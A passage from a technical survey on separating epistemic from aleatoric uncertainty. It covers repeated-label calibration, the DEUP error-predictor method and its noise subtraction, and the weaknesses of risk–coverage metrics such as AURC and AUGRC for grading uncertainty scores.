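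Ahdritz and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10H with up to 100 groups, defined by the predicted class and the classifier's confidence in it. They used half of the images to build the mixtures and the other half to test them. The error in the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the number of labels per image, k, increased, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views and close crops that people recognised easily, while those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous. The worst-case bound on the mixture's error is less encouraging because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. With ten classes and fifty labels per image, the bound is 0.71, where the largest possible distance is 2.

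More labels per input also require more inputs per group. With ten classes, there are 55 possible tallies of two labels but 2,002 of five, and the mixture has to estimate how often each occurs. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes cannot be repeated. A patient's illness, for example, runs its course only once.

The guarantees for pairs and for higher-order calibration also apply to groups of inputs, not to single inputs. A model that put all X-rays in one group could be perfectly calibrated and report a large, accurate epistemic uncertainty, but it would report the same value for every scan, which would not help a hospital decide which scans to send to a specialist. The inputs in each group also have to come from the population that supplied the repeated labels. If the hospital installs a new scanner, the model may put its images in an old group where they do not belong.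 The labels collected earlier cannot be used to detect this, but distance in feature space can, if the features have not collapsed.

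## Training a second model to predict the error

Lahlou and colleagues' method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), trains a second model to predict the main model's losses on data outside its training set, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. Unlike distance in feature space, the result can reflect how badly the network fits plentiful data. Pair training needs two measured outcomes per input, but DEUP can learn the losses from one, although its noise estimate may still need repeated measurements.

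### With a fixed training set

The simplest version needs a trained main model f and a held-out set that played no part in its training.

1. For each held-out pair (x′, y′), compute the loss ℓ(y′, f(x′)).
2. Train an error predictor e to predict these losses from the inputs, using squared loss.
3. For a new input x, report the estimated excess risk u(x) = e(x) − a(x), where a(x) is the noise estimate.

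Each held-out loss is a noisy sample of the pointwise risk. Training with squared loss averages out the noise, so with enough data and a flexible enough form, e approaches the pointwise risk. That risk includes the bias, which disagreement between models does not measure. At input 5, where the straight lines agree, held-out losses average 20, and the error predictor can learn that value.

It takes many examples to do so. If the outcome is Gaussian with noise variance σ² and the prediction misses the true mean by b, the squared loss has variance

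2σ⁴ + 4σ²b²

The standard deviation of a single loss is therefore 17 at input 5 and 30 at input 3. To reduce it to 1, we would have to average the losses on about 290 held-out examples like input 5, or 880 like input 3.

The error predictor should be fitted to losses on data held out from the main model, because training losses are too small. For a correctly specified linear model with p weights, fitted by least squares to n examples with noise variance σ², the average training loss is σ²(1 − p/n), while the average loss on new outcomes at the same inputs is σ²(1 + p/n). With 50 weights and 100 examples, these are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ². Subtracting the exact noise variance from the training loss gives −0.5σ², when the true excess risk is +0.5σ². The problem is worse for a network that memorises its training outcomes, because its training losses are all zero and the error predictor would learn to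 output zero.

Lahlou and colleagues criticize the loss-prediction module that Yoo and Kweon proposed in 2019 because it trains alongside the main network and learns only in-sample error. Training losses can still be useful in addition to held-out losses if a feature marks which points the main model has seen. The error predictor can then learn that errors are usually small at those points.

### Subtracting the noise

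Suppose that the noise estimates in the running example are exact and the error predictor is 10% too low at every input.

| Input | Predicted error e | Noise a | e − a | True excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 20 | −1.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 3 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 4 | 14.0 | 16 |

The result is close enough at inputs 2, 4 and 5. At input 3, an error of 2.1 in a prediction of about 20 is twice the excess risk and makes the estimate negative.

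Lahlou and colleagues got negative estimates in some regions of a small demonstration with noisy outcomes. They obtained a second outcome at each training point, fitted a straight line to ½(y₁ − y₂)², the two-repeat variance estimate, and subtracted the fitted value from the predicted error. The procedure allows this difference to be negative. They recommend replacing negative values with zero (clipping) or using a smoother version of clipping.

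Clipping can't make any single estimate worse, because the true excess risk is never negative. But it would tie inputs 1 and 3 at zero, so a ranking could no longer separate them. A smooth function such as log(1 + eᵘ) turns −0.1 into 0.64 and −1.1 into 0.29, which avoids the tie but preserves an order that is wrong in this case. Clipping also raises averages. If the true excess risk is zero everywhere and the estimates have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the clipped estimates average 0.4. It is therefore better to estimate the average excess risk of a group of inputs by averaging first and clipping afterwards.

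A few small negative values are normal. If they are large or common, the error predictor may have learned from training losses, or the noise estimate may include some of the model's error. The second problem would occur at input 5 if the noise estimate came from a network trained with the Gaussian likelihood, because that network outputs a variance of 20 there instead of 4. The subtraction would give 18 − 20 = −2, and clipping this to zero would hide the problem.

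Fitting the error predictor to the logarithm of the loss can also produce negative values. Lahlou and colleagues did this in several experiments because the losses varied over several orders of magnitude. Converting a predicted average logarithm back to the original scale gives less than the average loss. When the error consists only of Gaussian noise, as at input 1, the result is 28% of the pointwise risk, and subtracting the noise would give −0.72 instead of 0. They subtracted nothing in those experiments, so the problem did not arise, but log targets are a poor choice for anyone who intends to subtract the noise.

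### When a second model can improve on the first

A classifier already implies an estimate of its own loss. If it gives an event a probability of p and that probability is right, its expected squared loss is p(1 − p). Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, work out when a second model can do better. For an outcome y of 0 or 1, the actual loss differs from the implied one by

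(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

If the true probability is p*, this difference averages (p* − p)(1 − 2p). A second model can therefore predict the loss better only by finding inputs whose predicted probabilities are wrong on average.

Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 0.8 probability of recovery. Half the patients are older and have a true probability of 0.6, and the other half are younger and have a true probability of 1.

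| Patients | True probability | Expected loss | Loss implied by 0.8 | Noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Younger | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |

The model is calibrated on the whole group because it predicts 0.8 and 80% recover. A second model that uses age can still predict losses of 0.28 and 0.04 for the two age groups, instead of 0.16 for everyone. Adding age to the main model would also correct its predictions to 0.6 and 1.

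The general condition is multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average in every subgroup that a given class of functions can pick out. Gollakota and colleagues prove that if a second model reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimate by α, the main model has a multicalibration error of at least α/2, and the second model shows where. Conversely, if the main model has a multicalibration error of β, some second model can reduce the mean squared error by at least β². For squared loss, both results weight errors in the predicted probability p by 1 − 2p, so errors at p = 0.5 do not count, because the loss there is 0.25 whatever the outcome.

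They tested the relationship on data about credit defaults and bank marketing, with six kinds of classifier and four kinds of error predictor. The error predictor's advantage tended to be larger when calibration error in the worst of 13 or 15 subgroups was higher. It had an advantage over naive Bayes models, support vector machines and decision trees. Its advantage was negligible over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated on these data.

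This result applies to loss-prediction modules that share a classifier's internal features. At the end of training, either the module predicts the loss little better than the classifier's own probabilities do, or the classifier has failed to use available information. Gollakota and colleagues add that the module might still help during training by exposing such failures. It can also help if it has information the classifier lacked, such as a doctor's notes when the classifier was given only the patient's X-ray. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) restates the equivalence for zero–one loss.

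The theorem applies to only some uses of DEUP. It concerns binary classification, where the prediction implies an expected loss. An ordinary regression network outputs only a mean, which implies nothing about the size of its error, so a second model can supply that information. The theorem's comparison of the two models is also limited to a single distribution of inputs, and a classifier that is multicalibrated on that distribution can be badly wrong on others.

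Even a perfect prediction of the loss does not determine how much of it is epistemic, so DEUP depends on its noise estimate. The patient example also shows why p(1 − p) is a bad one. Subtracting it from the expected losses gives 0.12 for the older patients and −0.12 for the younger ones, although the excess risk is 0.04 for both.

### When data keep arriving

In some applications, people use a model's predictions to choose which training data to collect next. A chemist, for example, might use them to decide which compound to synthesise, then retrain the model on the result. Each result is expensive to obtain, so keeping a permanent held-out set would be wasteful. Lahlou and colleagues instead test the model on each new point before adding it to the training data.

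1. Fit the main model to the current dataset.
2. Fit the error predictor to the losses recorded so far.
3. Use the prediction and the estimated excess risk to choose a new input, and obtain its outcome.
4. Record the current model's loss at the new point.
5. Add the point to the dataset and start again.

The recorded losses come from different versions of the main model. Suppose the model misses the outcome at some input by 4, so the recorded loss is 16. After training on that point, the model may have a squared error of only 1 nearby. An error predictor that uses only the raw input x cannot represent both values. It needs features that describe the dataset behind each version of the model, and DEUP uses some or all of the following:

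- the raw input x;
- the log density of the current training data at x;
- the log variance of a Gaussian process or ensemble fitted to the current data;
- a bit that records whether x is in the training set.

Once the model trains on the new point, density there rises and variance falls. The error predictor can therefore associate the losses before and after training with different feature values.

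Lahlou and colleagues keep only each model's loss on the next point, so adding 50 points gives 50 records and requires no old models. Testing every past model on every later point would give 1,275 records but require 50 stored models.

A new project has no recorded losses, so they pre-fill the error predictor's training set by cross-validation. They split the initial data at random into K parts, train the main model and the density and variance estimators on all but one, and record the losses on the part left out. They repeat this with new splits until they have enough records. In the optimisation experiments, they made two random splits into halves and trained on each half in turn. They also recorded losses on the training half, which gave four records for every initial point. Models trained on half the data usually have larger errors than the final model, which is another reason the error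 predictor needs information about the dataset.

Random splits produce only familiar inputs, so Lahlou and colleagues hold out whole classes to simulate unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, ones. They divide the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and hold out one pair in each of five rounds. In each round, they train the main network and both estimators on the other eight classes and record losses on the held-out pair. Afterwards they retrain the network and both estimators on all ten classes. The main network gives each class a separate yes-or-no probability, so the correct answer for an image from a held-out class is "no" for every class, and its loss is well defined. The error predictor thus learns about unfamiliar images without data from outside CIFAR-10.

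Lahlou and colleagues estimate that DEUP with density and variance features takes about as much compute as an ensemble of five networks. Because the error predictor is trained separately, improving it does not make the main model less accurate.

### Function optimisation and CartPole

The optimisation experiments look for the maximum of an unknown function with as few evaluations as possible. Expected improvement, a standard rule, selects at each step the input with the highest average gain over the best value so far, counting any shortfall as zero. It treats the value at each input as Gaussian, with the model's prediction as the mean and its uncertainty as the standard deviation. Suppose the best value so far is 10 and the prediction at some distant input is 9. The expected improvement there is 1.15 if the standard deviation is 4, but practically zero if it is 0.1. An overconfident model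 can therefore keep the search near a local maximum it has already found.

Lahlou and colleagues began with a one-dimensional function that has several local maxima, and gave each method the same six starting points. DEUP used a neural network as the main model and a Gaussian process as the error predictor, with the raw input and the variance of another Gaussian process as features. The functions had no noise, so there was no aleatoric uncertainty to subtract from the predicted error. Of the methods they compared, only DEUP consistently found the global maximum within 56 evaluations, and the same was true for a two-dimensional function. In one dimension, an ordinary Gaussian process needed more than 50 steps on average and did worse than choosing points at random, which is hard to beat on such a short interval. MC dropout and an ensemble of three networks also did badly.

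The harder test was the Ackley function in ten dimensions:

20 exp(−0.2 √(mean of xᵢ²)) + exp(mean of cos 2πxᵢ) − 20 − e

The function has its maximum of 0 at the origin, and the cosine term creates many local maxima around it. Each search began with 20 points whose coordinates were all between −10 and 15. The ordinary Gaussian process got stuck in local maxima, while DEUP reached the global maximum in all three runs. Lahlou and colleagues also added DEUP to TuRBO, a leading method that fits several local Gaussian processes instead of a single global one. With 120 evaluations in total, the combination beat TuRBO alone, especially in higher dimensions.

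In these Ackley experiments, the main model was a Gaussian process and its variance was the error predictor's only feature. Any two points with the same variance therefore got the same uncertainty estimate, even if the model was badly biased at only one of them, so DEUP could not have located regions of bias here. It rescaled the variance to match the errors observed so far, which was enough for the search to keep making progress. The result supports learning from out-of-sample errors, but it is weak evidence that DEUP can identify where a model is most misspecified.

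The reinforcement-learning experiment used CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The error predictor learned to predict the squared difference between the estimate and the target from the log density of the state. Apart from a warm-up period and occasional random moves, the agent chose actions by the estimated reward plus a bonus proportional to the predicted error. The bonus encouraged it to explore where its estimates were poor.

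Over five runs, DEUP reached low regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) faster than an ordinary DQN, one with dropout and one with bootstrap resampling. Lahlou and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The error predictor learned from stored transitions that the Q-network also trained on, so training and testing were less separate in this experiment. They argue that even old transitions are normally out-of-sample because the training targets keep changing.

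Feature comparisons confirm that the raw input alone is not enough. On the one-dimensional function, features describing the dataset were essential, and adding the raw input to them could help. In the Ackley experiments, adding the raw input made the error predictor overfit and worsened the search. With images, adding it lowered the rank correlation with the error from 0.42 to 0.38.

### What other error predictors subtract

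Most applications of the idea subtract less than the full method does. In *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022), Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues applied it to COMET, a network that scores translation quality. They trained a second network, on a separate dataset, to predict the absolute difference between COMET's score and a human score. They subtract nothing, so the output estimates total uncertainty, although they often describe it as epistemic. The table gives the output's correlation with the actual error, averaged over language pairs, on two years of data from an annual translation contest.

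| Method | 2020 data | 2021 data |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.106 | 0.179 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Noise output | 0.177 | 0.307 |
| Noise output with MC dropout | 0.254 | 0.311 |
| Error predictor | 0.182 | 0.285 |

The error predictor did better than dropout and ensembles with much less computation, but overall it did no better than COMET trained to output its own noise variance. It had an advantage on the 2020 data because it trained on that year's human scores, which the other methods used only for calibration.

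The error predictor's strength was with unfamiliar text. Zerva and colleagues tested the methods on English–Russian translations of news, which resembled the training data, and of TED talks, which did not. The error predictor's average uncertainty was higher for the talks. The noise output hardly changed, and dropout and the ensemble gave lower uncertainty for the talks than for the news.

The error predictor was much worse than the noise output at detecting noise. COMET compares each translation with a human reference, so a bad reference makes the score unreliable. Zerva and colleagues scored the same translation with a good reference and a bad one, and checked which gave the higher uncertainty. The noise output was higher for the bad reference far more often than the error predictor was. Total uncertainty rises when the reference is bad, so the error predictor failed to capture part of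 what it was meant to estimate.

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) subtracts a noise term from the predicted loss in a system that ranks about a hundred American stocks by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The loss is the distance between a stock's predicted and actual percentile rank. A set of small decision trees, trained only on earlier periods, predicts the loss from 11 features. The noise term is the 10th percentile of the losses over 60 past trading days whose returns are already known, and negative differences become zero.

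This noise term is the same for every stock on a given date, so subtracting it cannot change their order, apart from ties at zero. It is also far too small to represent the irreducible loss. If returns were completely unpredictable and actual ranks were therefore random, the average loss would be 0.33, all of it noise. The 10th percentile would be only 0.05, so the subtraction would still leave 0.28 labelled epistemic. Sanderink's average epistemic score was about 0.27. Sanderink also tried to estimate the noise for individual stocks, but at the 20-day horizon the estimate had a correlation of only 0.024 with the losses.

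The raw prediction also had a higher rank correlation with the losses (0.192) than the difference did (0.144). If the noise term is the same for every prediction on a given date, the drop in correlation must come from comparisons between dates or from ties. Sanderink defends the score by arguing that it should improve decisions even if it doesn't isolate a theoretical quantity.

Some of the error that the second model predicts follows from how the loss is defined. The predicted rank of a stock at the top can be wrong by up to 100 percentile points, while that of a stock in the middle can be wrong by only 50. If returns were random, the average loss would be 0.25 for the fifth of stocks ranked nearest the middle and 0.45 for the fifth at the extremes. When Sanderink sorted stocks by epistemic score, the average loss between 2016 and 2023 rose from 0.265 in the lowest fifth to 0.400 in the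 highest. The predicted rank was the error predictor's most important feature, so a large part of this increase may be unrelated to what the first model failed to learn. For the same reason, reducing every position in proportion to its uncertainty would shrink the first model's strongest recommendations most, so Sanderink reduces only the most uncertain 15%.

| Application | Target of the second model | Amount subtracted |
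|---|---|---|
| DEUP, general method | Out-of-sample loss | Noise estimate for each input |
| DEUP, function optimisation | Squared error | Nothing, since there is no noise |
| DEUP, CartPole | Squared difference from the training target | Nothing |
| Zerva and colleagues | Absolute error of a quality score | Nothing |
| Sanderink | Error in percentile rank | One value per date |

### Whether the error predictor can extrapolate

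One objection to DEUP is that the error predictor is also a learned model, with epistemic uncertainty of its own. That uncertainty is likely to be greatest far from the training data, where the main model most needs checking.

Bengs and colleagues criticise learning uncertainty through loss minimisation. Lahlou and colleagues reply that the task is easier when the error predictor receives features that describe the dataset, such as log density. The criticism applies only partly, because single labels cannot train a distribution over probabilities but can train an estimate of the average loss. Extrapolation is the harder problem, and the features help with it. Suppose that recorded losses average 3 where the log density is −2, and 12 where it is −5. A new input in an empty region with a log density of −5 gets a predicted loss of 12, even though nobody has measured a loss near it, because the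 error predictor was trained on losses at that density.

This works only if density and error are related in the same way everywhere. The true function may be smooth in one sparse region and irregular in another equally sparse one, and an error predictor that uses only density would predict the same loss in both. An input with a log density of −50 would also be outside the recorded range. Holding out classes extends this range, but only as far as the held-out classes differ from the rest. An error predictor trained on photographs from held-out animal classes may still be inaccurate on a medical scan.

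A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes is harder still, because the inputs may look normal. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) examines this for stock rankings. An error predictor trained on a mixture of market conditions learns the average loss over that mixture. Suppose stocks with certain features have an expected loss of 0.3 in calm periods and 0.5 in turbulent ones, and one training day in ten is turbulent. If the features do not distinguish the periods, the error predictor outputs 0.32 in both.

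Sanderink observed such a failure. In 2024 a rally in AI stocks sharply weakened the ranking model, but the average epistemic score was slightly lower during the worst months (0.259) than at other times (0.271), even though the error predictor's features included market volatility and recent market returns. Daily summaries of the score, such as its average, were no better than chance at predicting whether the ranking would work on a given day, with an AUROC of about 0.50. A monitor based mainly on the ranking model's recent results reached 0.72, although it had to wait 20 trading days for each result.

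The error predictor could still identify which stocks had the riskier predictions on a given day. The rank correlation between its score and the loss was 0.142 before 2024 and 0.192 afterwards. However, the score did not show that the model as a whole had stopped working.

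## Testing a score by rejecting difficult inputs

The value of an uncertainty score depends partly on how much loss a user can avoid by acting on it. Selective prediction measures this directly by having the model abstain on the inputs with the highest scores and checking how far the average loss falls on the rest. Researchers often use this test to grade estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The test suits estimates of pointwise risk, but a perfect estimate of excess risk can do badly on it.

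### Building a risk–coverage curve

The test needs a trained model, a score and a set of test inputs with known outcomes.

1. Compute the score and the model's loss for each of the N test inputs.
2. Sort the inputs from the lowest score to the highest.
3. For each k from 1 to N, accept the first k inputs and average their losses. Call this average Rₖ. The coverage is k/N.
4. Plot Rₖ against coverage.

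The result is the risk–coverage curve. Its area, AURC, summarises it in one number, and lower is better:

AURC = (1/N) Σ Rₖ

We can build the curve for the running example from the true pointwise risks. The table compares two perfect scores, one equal to the pointwise risk and one equal to the excess risk.

| Coverage | Accepted by pointwise risk | Average risk | Accepted by excess risk | Average risk |
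|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 1, 2 | 3.5 | 1, 3 | 11 |
| 60% | 1, 2, 4 | 6.33 | 1, 2, 3 | 9.33 |
| 80% | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 9.75 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| 100% | all | 12 | all | 12 |
| AURC | | 6.52 | | 8.67 |

At 60% coverage, rejecting by pointwise risk removes inputs 3 and 5 and leaves an average risk of 6.33. Rejecting by excess risk removes inputs 4 and 5 and leaves an average of 9.33, because it keeps input 3, which has the largest pointwise risk.

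The test needs only one outcome per input on a real dataset, because the curve plots losses averaged over many inputs, which cancels most of the noise in individual losses. This probably explains much of the test's popularity.

Some papers plot accuracy against the share of inputs rejected. The rejection rate is one minus the coverage, and under zero–one loss, accuracy is one minus the average loss. The accuracy–rejection curve therefore contains the same information as the risk–coverage curve. Its area is 1 − AURC, so a larger area is better.

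An AURC is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the score. Paplhám and colleagues rescale it so that the best possible ordering gets 0 and a random ordering gets 1:

normalised AURC = (AURC − best) / (random − best)

A random ordering has the model's average loss, 12 in the example, at every coverage. The perfect excess-risk score therefore gets (8.67 − 6.52)/(12 − 6.52) = 0.39. A score that rejects the wrong inputs can get a value above 1. A related measure, E-AURC, subtracts the best area without dividing.

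Papers differ in what they count as the best ordering. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) places every correct prediction before every error, which no score can achieve when outcomes are noisy. If a model predicts fair coin flips, that ordering has an AURC of 0.15, but any real score has an AURC of about 0.5, so even a score equal to the true pointwise risk would appear no better than chance. Paplhám and colleagues order the inputs by their true pointwise risk, so a score equal to that risk has an excess AURC of 0 over the best ordering.

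Tied scores can also distort the result. In the last section, clipping gave inputs 1 and 3 the same score of zero. The normalised AURC is 0.39 if the sorting program puts input 1 first and 1.12 if it puts input 3 first. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests scores for image classifiers, averages over all orders within a tie, which gives 0.76 here.

### The weight of confident errors

AURC gives some inputs far more weight than others. The first input accepted is part of every average Rₖ, while the last is part of only one. Collecting the terms shows that the loss in position j has the weight

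wⱼ = (1/N) · ( 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N )

With five inputs, the weights from first to last rank are 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04. The excess-risk score ranks input 3 second, so its risk of 21 contributes 5.39 to the AURC of 8.67. It would contribute only 0.84 if it were ranked last.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weights for an infinitely large test set. An input's weight relative to the average is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with a higher uncertainty score. The weight is 0.69 for an input with the median score and at least 4.6 for the most confident 1%. In a test set of 10,000 images, the most confident prediction counts 9.8 times as much as the average one. The paper also shows that the AURC of a finite test set is generally biased, though the bias disappears as the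 set grows.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that these weights make AURC unsuitable for comparing methods. A model can be more accurate than another and rank its errors better but still have a worse AURC. The table shows this with three classifiers that each make ten predictions. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction.

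| Positions of the errors (1 = most confident) | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The classifier with errors in positions 1 and 10 has the worst AURC because its most confident prediction is wrong. The classifier with three errors has a better AURC, even though it is less accurate and worse at ranking its errors.

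Traub and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the entropy of MC dropout's predictions had a better AURC than the confidence score of another method, DeepGamblers, even though DeepGamblers was more accurate and ranked its errors better. Only four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were among its most confident 27% of predictions, but they were enough to make its risk-coverage curve much worse. The images behind both methods' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may magnify the effect of labeling mistakes.

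Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the sum of the accepted losses by N instead of k. Under zero–one loss, each point on the new curve is the share of all inputs on which the model makes an error without abstaining. The weight of an error now falls in a straight line, from twice the average for the most confident prediction to almost zero for the least confident. For a classifier with accuracy a, the area is

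AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Improving either accuracy or AUROC always lowers the area. Traub and colleagues interpret this area as the probability that two randomly drawn predictions are both errors, or that only one is an error and it has the higher confidence. By their formula, the area is half that probability.

They compared 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. AUGRC can also be computed in more than one way, so a report should state which it uses. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, as the table above does. Averaging the points instead adds the error rate divided by 2N, which can reverse a close comparison between classifiers with different error rates.

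Weighting confident errors heavily can be desirable. The malware study keeps E-AURC as its main summary because it focuses on the errors that remain at low coverage. Its rankings by the two measures were similar anyway, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Traub and colleagues accept the average loss on accepted inputs as the right measure at a fixed threshold, since it is the risk faced by a patient whose prediction is accepted, but they object to averaging it over all thresholds.

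If the loss only counts errors, neither area reflects how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two language models with errors in the same positions always have the same AURC, however serious those errors are, and that AURC can rank the less useful of two models as better. Weighting errors by their seriousness in the loss addresses this, since the curve works with any loss.

### Why a perfect epistemic score does badly

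The weights also explain the excess-risk score's result of 0.39. They decrease from the first position to the last, so the weighted sum is smallest when inputs are ordered from lowest expected loss to highest. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove this with the rearrangement inequality, by which pairing the largest weights with the smallest values minimises the total. The expected loss at an input is its pointwise risk, so the best possible score for this test is total uncertainty. AUGRC also has decreasing weights, so switching to it doesn't help. The perfect excess-risk score gets 0.46 under AUGRC, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

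A score that contained only the noise variance would get a normalised AURC of 0, the best possible value, because the noise variances put the inputs in the same order as their pointwise risks. The variances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 for inputs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 3. Anyone using the test to grade epistemic estimates would therefore give a perfect grade to a score that contains no information about epistemic uncertainty.

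Accuracy–rejection curves are nevertheless commonly used to compare measures of epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues used them on the grounds that epistemic uncertainty should be higher for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones. That holds only for errors caused by the model's lack of knowledge, not for errors caused by randomness in outcomes whose probabilities the model knows. Hofman and colleagues call the practice "somewhat questionable" because it evaluates the measures on a task they are not suited to.

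Hofman and colleagues add that the score should use the same loss as the test. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one image and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for another. If the probabilities are right, the chance of a wrong classification is 0.5 for the first image and 0.4 for the second, so a user who wants to avoid errors should reject the first image first. Entropy gives the opposite order, because it is 0.69 for the first image and 0.95 for the second. Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest to classify forest cover and tested its total uncertainty under log loss, the Brier score and zero–one loss. Rejection worked best when the score and the test used the same loss, most clearly with zero–one loss. The result depends on reasonably accurate uncertainty estimates, and they warn that poor ones make the ranking less clear.

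### Rejecting by excess risk

Whether to reject by pointwise risk or by excess risk depends on what happens to a rejected input. Chow's rule, the classical answer from 1970, assumes that every rejection incurs a fixed loss ε, so the model should predict when its expected loss is at most ε and abstain otherwise.

A fixed rejection penalty suits a machine that discards doubtful items, but it is less suitable when a person takes them over, because the outcome is as noisy for the person as for the model. Suppose the expert predicts as well as possible and consulting them adds a penalty δ. The expected loss is then A(x) + δ if the model passes on the input, and A(x) plus the model's excess risk if it predicts. Since A(x) appears in both, the model should predict when its excess risk is at most δ.

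The table gives the total cost over the five inputs when a rejection costs 15, and when an expert charges a fee of 5.

| Rejected inputs | Fixed cost of 15 | Expert with a fee of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 3 and 5 (highest pointwise risk) | 49 | 53 |
| 4 and 5 (highest excess risk) | 58 | 45 |

With the expert, sending input 3 wastes the fee, because the expert's own expected loss there is 20 and the model's is 21.

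Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, derive this second rule for a model that learns from limited data. The penalty is the model's loss minus the Bayes predictor's loss when the model predicts, and δ when it abstains. The best policy keeps the ordinary Bayesian prediction and abstains when the expected excess risk exceeds δ. For this prediction, as the first section noted, the expected excess risk is the posterior variance under squared loss and the mutual information under log loss. The rule therefore shows how to use these familiar measures to decide when to abstain, though a misspecified posterior would also make it reject the wrong inputs.

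To test a score for this purpose, one plots the average excess risk of the accepted inputs against coverage. In the running example, the excess-risk–coverage curve has the following values.

| Coverage | Rejecting by pointwise risk | Rejecting by excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 4.33 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 7.25 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Area | 3.92 | 2.33 |

The perfect pointwise-risk score now gets a normalised area of 0.43. Using it to reject input 3 raises the average excess risk from 6 to 7.25, because the model predicts that input almost as well as possible.

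Franc and Paplham compared the rules on synthetic data. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew a cubic polynomial from a prior and generated outcomes whose noise variance rose from about 1.5 at x = −2 to 4.1 at x = 2. Rejecting by epistemic uncertainty gave the smallest area under the excess-risk–coverage curve for every training-set size. With few examples, rejecting by total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the total was epistemic. With more examples, noise dominated the total, so the results increasingly resembled those of rejecting by noise alone. The Bayesian models were given the noise variance and the form of the true function, so the experiment confirms the theory but does not test rejection with a neural network.

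Plotting this curve on real data requires repeated labels for each input. Under squared loss, two labels per input are enough, because the tester can estimate each point on the curve by averaging over many inputs the product (Y₁ − f)(Y₂ − f) from the section on single networks. Under log loss, the tester needs enough labels to estimate each input's outcome distribution.

### Trading risk against excess risk

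Some users need to limit both quantities. A hospital might want accepted forecasts to have a low average error, and also want few of those errors to be ones that a specialist would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues look for the largest coverage at which the average risk stays within a budget r and the average excess risk within a budget γ. They prove that the solution always has the same form, which is to accept x when

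(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · ER(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some λ between ½ and 1. Setting λ to ½ ranks inputs by pointwise risk, and setting it to 1 ranks them by excess risk. The same form solves the problems of minimising risk or excess risk at a required coverage.

The range of λ follows from how the budgets work. Every accepted input adds to the average risk and to the average excess risk. If we put a price p on risk and a price q on excess risk, accepting x costs

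p · (A(x) + ER(x)) + q · ER(x) = p · A(x) + (p + q) · ER(x)

and the model should accept the inputs for which this is lowest. Excess risk counts towards both budgets and noise towards only one, so excess risk never gets the smaller weight.

In the running example, setting λ to 0.6 gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. At 80% coverage, the model then rejects input 5 instead of input 3. Compared with ranking by pointwise risk, the average risk rises from 9.75 to 10, but the average excess risk falls from 7.25 to 3.5. At 60% coverage, both rankings accept the same inputs.

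The theorem suggests a way to judge whether a method separates the two uncertainties usefully. If a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates were perfect, weighted sums of them would achieve every optimal combination of coverage, risk and excess risk. The Pareto gap measures how far a method falls short of this. For each optimal combination, Paplhám and colleagues find the closest combination the method can reach with any weights and threshold, and measure the distance between the two, counting only the quantities on which the method is worse. They average these distances and rescale the result so that 0 is optimal and 1 corresponds to a random ordering.

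Earlier work judged the separation by the rank correlation between the two estimates and treated a high correlation as a failure. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true components may be correlated, for example when a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images. The true components have a rank correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and 0.4 in the running example. Accurate estimates should reproduce the true correlation, so uncorrelated estimates would be wrong in both cases.

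### Comparing fourteen methods on repeated labels

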